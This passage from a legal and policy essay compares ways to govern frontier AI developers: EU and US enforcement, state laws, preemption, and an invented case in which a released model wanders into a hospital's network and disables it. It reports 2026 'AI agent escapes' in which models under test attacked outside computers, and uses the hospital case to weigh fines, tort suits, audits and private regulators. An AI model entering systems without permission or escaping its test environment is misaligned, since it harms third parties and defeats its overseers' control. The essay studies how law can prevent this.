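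Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion and sells nothing would fall below the $500 million revenue threshold, whereas a threshold based on research spending would catch it. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies even more strongly to any test based on company size, because a small firm could build a specialised biological model that was more dangerous than a large firm's chatbot. Regulating big companies is a reasonable response to general-purpose AI, but narrow tools would need other laws.

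The strictest option is to require a regulator's approval before release. This avoids much of the difficulty of writing a limit, because the regulator only has to judge each model individually. The test could be as vague as "no unreasonable risk", but the developer would learn what it meant for its model before release, rather than in court, as it would under a duty of care. Approval also keeps a model from being released when nobody can tell whether it is safe, whereas a system of fines lets the company release it.

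Requiring approval before release has considerable drawbacks. Officials who would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product may refuse too often, and long queues favour companies that can afford to wait. Approval would also be only as good as the tests behind it, and it would not protect against a model that escapes from the laboratory before release. The case for it therefore depends heavily on whether the regulator could hire people able to evaluate a frontier model, and on how bad the worst outcome is. For an ordinary chatbot upgrade, the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits.

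### Enforcement so far

Europe's duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. The Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks, and it received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December, or possibly January. The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules.

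The companies have a serious legal argument. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the attacks came from models under test. Yet Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that stem from "the development" of their models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model got out of the test environment and affected the European market. That reading makes practical sense, since an exemption for research should not cover breaking into somebody else's computers, but it is less clear that the text supports it, and a court may have to decide.

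In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has used a much older and vaguer law, the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month Axios reported that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of this ban. It can obtain an order that turns the general standard into specific requirements for that company, and seek penalties if the company disobeys. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and might change how it designs its models.

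California's suit against OpenAI also rests on general law. So far, American authorities have responded to the summer's attacks mainly by applying standards that legislators wrote long before frontier AI existed.

This supports standards, much as Armour and Gordon argued in the case of banks. It only modestly supports open-ended director duties, because public agencies with subpoena powers are enforcing these standards against companies, while section 172 and the oversight duty depend on the company or its shareholders to enforce them. The comparison with specific AI statutes is also preliminary, since two of the three state laws had not taken effect by the start of December 2026 and nobody yet knows how either case will end.

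### Congress, the White House and the states

Congress has not passed a statute of this kind. In December 2026, the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals in "The strongest AI bills yet". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, contains no binding federal safety standards.
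- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways they did not intend.

The last of these comes closest to combining Shavell's two tools. On-site evaluators would reduce the developer's advantage in knowledge, and liability would give it a reason to go beyond the minimum. But liability would have the least effect in the worst cases, because a developer could be judgment-proof, unable to pay for a catastrophe. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

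The White House has preferred voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026 companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. This could bring audits a year before Illinois requires them, and to companies that any single state might struggle to supervise. But a company faces no penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment unless it misleads the public about keeping it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that voluntary programmes weakened support for regulation most when every company in an industry joined, and the accord includes most of the leading American developers.

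A dispute over preemption, the doctrine under which federal law displaces state law, underlies these proposals. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so the administration needs Congress to pass a law or a court to find that the statute conflicts with existing federal law.

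Companies argue that they cannot build one model to satisfy fifty legislatures. This is sound in principle but weaker against the laws passed so far, because the three states use almost the same definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists reporting speed among the critical differences between New York and California, but a company can meet both deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours. Conflicting safety limits would be a real obstacle, but no state has set any.

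Reincorporating in another state changes which corporate law governs a company, but it does not exempt the company from the first state's AI law. New York's Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, so it would still apply to a developer that moved its charter to Nevada. To avoid the Act, the developer would have to give up its New York customers.

A federal law could still be better for the public if it had a stronger regulator and real penalties. The danger is a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws. The bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic called the wording on state laws imprecise and said it would rewrite it. According to Transformer, none of the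 three main proposals would displace stronger state laws.

California and Illinois have prepared for federal regulation. California may accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the requirements are at least substantially equivalent. Illinois lets a developer satisfy its whole Act by complying with a federal regime, but only if that regime includes comparable independent audits. These clauses protect the states' standards only as long as Congress does not override state law.

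## Proposals that join statutory requirements to directors' duties

California, New York and Illinois can fine an AI developer, but the money does not go to the people the developer has hurt. Directors who ignore a danger can owe damages, but they owe them to the company. Lawyers and policy researchers have proposed several ways to join statutory requirements to directors' duties, so that the people who run a developer face consequences when it breaks a public rule or injures an outsider.

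### A hospital that never bought the model

An invented incident makes the proposals easier to compare. A listed AI developer incorporated in Delaware, with $20 billion in annual revenue, has published a safety plan that promises to hold back any model that enters computer systems without permission during testing. Its new model does so in 3 of 200 test runs. A safeguard would cost $10 million, mostly in delayed sales, and the developer releases the model without it. A software supplier in California then asks the model to look for faults in the supplier's network. The model follows a connection into a hospital's systems and disables them for nine days. Three patients die and eleven are seriously injured. The harm totals $200 million, with $80 million borne by the hospital and $120 million by patients and their families.

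Suppose the safeguard would have cost $10 million and cut the chance of such an incident from 10% to 2%. It would have prevented $16 million of expected harm, so the public would have wanted the developer to pay for it. Four legal actions could follow, although the three state AI laws do not provide for the fourth.

| Action | Who brings it | What they must prove | Who gets the money | Likely effect before release |
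|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine under SB 53 | California's attorney general | The developer did not follow its published plan | The state | Little, or a vaguer plan |
| Derivative suit | Shareholders | Directors set up no reporting system, or knowingly ignored a warning | The developer | Test results reach the board |
| Tort claim | Patients, families, the hospital | Negligence or a defective product, which caused the injury | The victims | The safeguard, if victims usually win |
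| Penalty on a named executive | A regulator | The executive did not take reasonable steps | The state | The safeguard, if the penalty is large or does not wait for an injury |

The fine is the easiest to obtain, because the plan and the test log are almost enough to prove the breach. But it cannot exceed $1 million, a tenth of the cost of the safeguard.

### What the patients would have to prove

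Only the tort claim pays the people who were hurt. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) reviews the early cases on harm done by AI and finds that courts have mostly coped with existing law. They look at how the company designed, tested and supervised the software, not whether the software itself did wrong. A tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for false information from its website chatbot. A Florida court held that Character Technologies and Google owed a duty of care over a chatbot that allegedly led a child to suicide, and the case then settled. OpenAI defeated a defamation claim over statements that ChatGPT had generated. In cases about false output, courts have given weight to warnings and disclaimers, but these would help the developer less against the hospital, which was not a user and never saw them.

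The patients might struggle to show that the harm was foreseeable, because the developer could say that nobody would have predicted this route into this hospital. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* rejects that defence, arguing that a new or obscure path to an injury should not excuse a developer from responsibility. The three bad test runs would probably show that the harm was foreseeable, if the patients' lawyers obtained them. A developer that had never run the test would have no such log to hand over, which gives developers a reason not to test.

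*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that American courts could use voluntary standards to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Courts can already find a company careless when its whole industry does the same. In 1932 a tugboat's owner lost a case for not carrying a working radio, although tugs commonly went without one. The US standards agency NIST has published a voluntary framework that calls for a plan to halt any AI system whose risks are unacceptable. A developer without tests or such a plan might therefore be negligent even if its rivals had neither. But NIST tells companies to apply the framework as best suits them, so a court could decide that it sets no minimum.

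The hospital would also have to persuade the court that disabled computers count as damaged property, because negligence law seldom compensates people who lose only money.

If victims won 40% of the time, a developer without the safeguard could expect to pay $8 million in damages (10% × 40% × $200 million), while a careful one would owe nothing. Even if the developer without the safeguard also faced a certain $1 million fine, installing the safeguard would save it only $9 million, which is $1 million less than the safeguard would cost.

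The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, the AI safety group's template for state legislators, would improve victims' odds of winning in court. It classes a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Victims would still have to prove a defect, so this is not full strict liability, but courts would be directed to consider factors including whether a person could realistically have stopped the model and how thoroughly the developer tested it. The developer would have to keep its test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against it, so skipping tests would hurt its case.

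If the bill raised the victims' success rate to 60%, the safeguard would save the developer $12 million, and a profit-maximising board would buy it. Under full strict liability, careful developers would also pay, and the safeguard removes only eight of the ten percentage points of risk, so the board would buy it only if the success rate exceeded 62.5%. Victims might well reach that rate because they would have less to prove. Petrin doubts that strict liability makes sense for AI in general, since a scheduling assistant and a self-driving car carry very different risks, but would accept it for particular uses.

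Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes making tort law the main control on frontier development. Only about half of the money that defendants pay in American tort cases reaches victims, against an estimated 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Ball also argues that judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time, and that victims would sue whoever was richest. The low share reaching victims is a good argument for a compensation fund, but a weaker argument against using tort law for deterrence, because a developer that pays $200 million has the same reason to be careful wherever the money goes.

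### From a verdict to the boardroom

A tort verdict also increases the amount shareholders could recover by suing the directors. Until the patients win, the developer may have lost little more than the fine, but a verdict can increase its losses by as much as $200 million.

Petrin, who objected in 2010 to outsiders suing directors personally, thinks suits against the company will shape directors' duties instead. A board may not have foreseen the first injury of its kind, but once people have sued successfully over it, directors will find it hard to defend doing nothing about similar dangers.

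In *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that a verdict finding a product's design unreasonably dangerous creates a legal risk, which a board cannot dismiss as ordinary business risk. Product safety therefore becomes "mission-critical", and the oversight duty requires directors to monitor it. His main example is a March 2026 verdict in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenage user. The jury awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. Both sums are small for companies of that size, but directors who ignored the verdict would be ignoring a warning of similar claims.

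This doesn't help the first hospital, because somebody has to suffer an injury and win a case before the board is on notice. A statute can put the board on notice earlier. Directors who knew about the three test runs and approved the release would have knowingly let the company break SB 53. That could expose them to a suit over the company's whole loss, even if the fine were small.

The shareholders would have to prove what the directors knew. If the test results had gone no further than the head of research, the suit would probably fail, as long as the board had some system for receiving safety information. It would also fail if the plan had promised only "appropriate measures", since approving the release would then look like a business decision. Even a successful suit might cost the directors nothing if insurers paid. When Petrin wrote in May 2026, nobody had yet tested Delaware's oversight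 duty on AI.

Gadinis sees a familiar pattern in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over ChatGPT's alleged effect on a vulnerable user. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch ahead of a competitor. If that is true, the request is the sort of warning that oversight cases depend on. But Gadinis accepts that the oversight duty requires attention "without specifying conclusions", so a board could discuss such a request carefully and still refuse it.

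In *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, Montagnani and Passador (2026) focus on when courts should defer to directors. Judges defer because they assume that directors exercised their own judgment. The EU AI Act does not regulate boards, but it requires risk assessments, records and human oversight, and Montagnani and Passador argue that directors must therefore show more to deserve deference. They distinguish boards that lack the required documents, boards that never question how a system works, and boards that knowingly tolerate a danger.

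If the developer's directors received the test log and asked nothing about it, then on this argument a court should not defer to them, because they exercised no judgment. A Delaware court would probably still excuse them from liability if they had been careless rather than disloyal, but a court applying an ordinary duty of care might not. Montagnani and Passador were writing about companies that use AI, for instance to hire staff or approve loans, so extending their argument to developers is an inference. Even if it does extend to developers, the patients could not use it.

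### Auditors and named executives

Directors can act only on the information they receive. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team inside the developer that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Its members would attend meetings, interview staff and check whether the company follows its own safety plan. Employees could also take concerns to them.

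Internal audit would have been a cheap way to prevent the hospital incident. An auditor comparing the plan with the test log would have found the breach before release and told the board, and the directors would then have had to delay the model or knowingly break the law. But a board that prefers not to know about breaches has a reason to keep the audit team small. Schuett also warns that managers can capture internal auditors, that few people understand both auditing and AI, and that nobody has developed methods for auditing frontier AI.

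Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett found no study of internal audit's effects at frontier developers. Six companies have promised the White House that they will have internal safety teams in place by the end of 2026. Those teams could provide some evidence, depending on whom they report to.

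Kierans and colleagues would add independent safety boards that can halt development, but they place the duty of care on the company. A law could instead penalise the person who makes the decision, as Britain's Senior Managers Regime does at banks. It would require the developer to name the executive responsible for releases, and a regulator could penalise her if she did not take reasonable steps to follow the safety plan.

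The size of that penalty matters less than when the regulator can impose it. With victims winning 40% of the time, the safeguard costs the company a net $2 million, of which an executive with 0.5% of the shares bears $10,000. If the regulator can act only after an incident, and penalises her in a quarter of incidents, a $100,000 fine, about what the former TSB executive paid in Britain, has an expected cost of $2,500, so she skips the safeguard. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of $25,000, so she buys it. But the $100,000 fine also has an expected cost of $25,000 if the regulator can fine her for ignoring the failed test, even when no one is hurt, and has a one-in-four chance of catching and fining her. A $500,000 bonus for launching on time would outweigh the expected cost of any of these fines.

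Criminal penalties are harder to apply to AI, because many offences require that someone knew of or intended the wrong. Petrin, in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, expects the gaps in existing law to be narrow but counts this as one. Tech Policy Press's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes a new corporate offence in response to the 2026 attacks by developers' agents. The offence would punish the company, so shareholders would bear any fine.

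### Licensed private regulators

SB 53 lets the developer decide how much testing is enough, and tort law leaves that decision to a court after the injury. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would instead give it to private regulators that compete for customers under government licence, an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the outcome, such as a maximum rate at which a model enters systems without permission. The private regulators would work out how to test for it and what developers must do to meet it. Every developer would have to stay in good standing with one of these regulators or face penalties. If a regulator's methods failed to deliver the outcome, the government could suspend or withdraw its licence.

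Under this system, someone other than the developer would have run the test on the hospital model and could have refused to pass it. Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield answers that a regulator would lose all its customers if it lost its licence. This threat works when the government can measure failure, as it could by repeating the test for unauthorised entry. It works much less well for a disaster that happens once in fifty years, because a lax regulator could prosper for decades before anyone noticed.

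Hadfield compares the idea with FINRA, the private body that regulates American securities dealers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA is only a partial test of the design, because it has no competitors and the Commission approves its rules instead of judging it by outcomes.

Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that passed a licensed body's yearly audit would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revoked a body's licence, every developer it had certified would lose that protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax bodies.

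It is unclear whether the protection would cover the hospital incident. Ball would keep developers liable for models that escape during their own tests, but a customer was using this model and had made an innocent request. *Acting with AI* (2026) separates "autonomous drift" by an AI agent from cases where a person uses the agent as a tool or plans with it. The hospital case fits drift better than misuse. If a court called it misuse, the patients would have to prove at least gross negligence, though the failed test might be enough to prove it.

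The hospital figures also show a weakness in the incentive to join. A developer that expects to pay $8 million in damages will not spend $10 million on a safeguard to escape them, so the offer attracts developers mainly where tort law is already strong. Ball expects that certification would also help win over cautious business customers, which could make up the difference. Ball also considers a softer version, in which a certified developer would start with a presumption that it took reasonable care, and the patients could rebut that presumption with the test log.

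Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar exchange, in which federal certification would cap a developer's liability. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the American nuclear industry pays after an accident. They acknowledge that the harm from a disaster could exceed the cap. Victims would then need the government to pay the rest.

### Paperwork, over-caution and blame

Montagnani and Passador worry that the AI Act's requirements could become what the accounting scholar Michael Power calls "rituals of verification", with companies producing complete files about systems that nobody had seriously questioned. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Boeing's door-plug case raised the same worry.

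The proposals differ in how well they guard against this. An auditor who sits in on the release meeting will learn more than one who reads the minutes, and a private regulator that runs its own tests does not have to rely on the developer's files. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a shutdown control that operators could not realistically have used in time would not protect the developer. Its rule on missing records would also discourage lawyers from advising staff to write less down. Six years is too short for a harm that emerges as slowly as PFOA's, but probably long enough for harm to a hospital's computers.

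How over-cautious developers become depends mostly on how large the payments are compared with the harm, as with personal judgments against directors. If juries doubled the damages, a developer that always had to pay would spend up to $32 million on a safeguard worth $16 million to the public. Delay can also hurt patients, for instance if the model would have helped doctors read scans, and developers don't pay damages for releasing a useful product late. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set American AI development back by months.

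Letting developers rely on a regulator's approval would reduce that fear, but victims would bear the losses from the regulator's mistakes. The Future of Life Institute's bill puts that risk on the developer, because following a regulation would not by itself defeat a claim, while Ball would put much of it on the victims. Developers are better placed than victims to find such mistakes, which favours the bill, but only if courts can tell careful developers from careless ones.

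Ordinary contracts can also shift liability to whoever has the least power. They often require the business that uses a model to cover the developer's losses, so the software supplier could end up paying for the hospital. The bill would make such clauses void. It would also let the patients collect full damages from any company in the chain whose conduct helped to cause the harm, and those companies would then divide the cost among themselves. The patients would probably sue the developer because it has the most money. Ball thinks this is unfair to model developers and gives the example of Manus, a Chinese AI agent built partly on Anthropic's model. If Manus injured somebody, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm.

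A law that held the head of safety responsible would make her a scapegoat if she had no power to stop a release, so it should name the executive who has that power. The bill excludes directors who do not manage the development or release of models, but its definition of a developer appears to cover individuals who do.

Petrin expects the law to move the other way, towards duties that fall on the company as a whole, with managers answerable mainly for the systems they set up, because harm from AI often comes from many people and programs at once, with no single person clearly at fault. This describes the hospital case well if the test results got lost between teams, but not if one executive read the log and signed the release.
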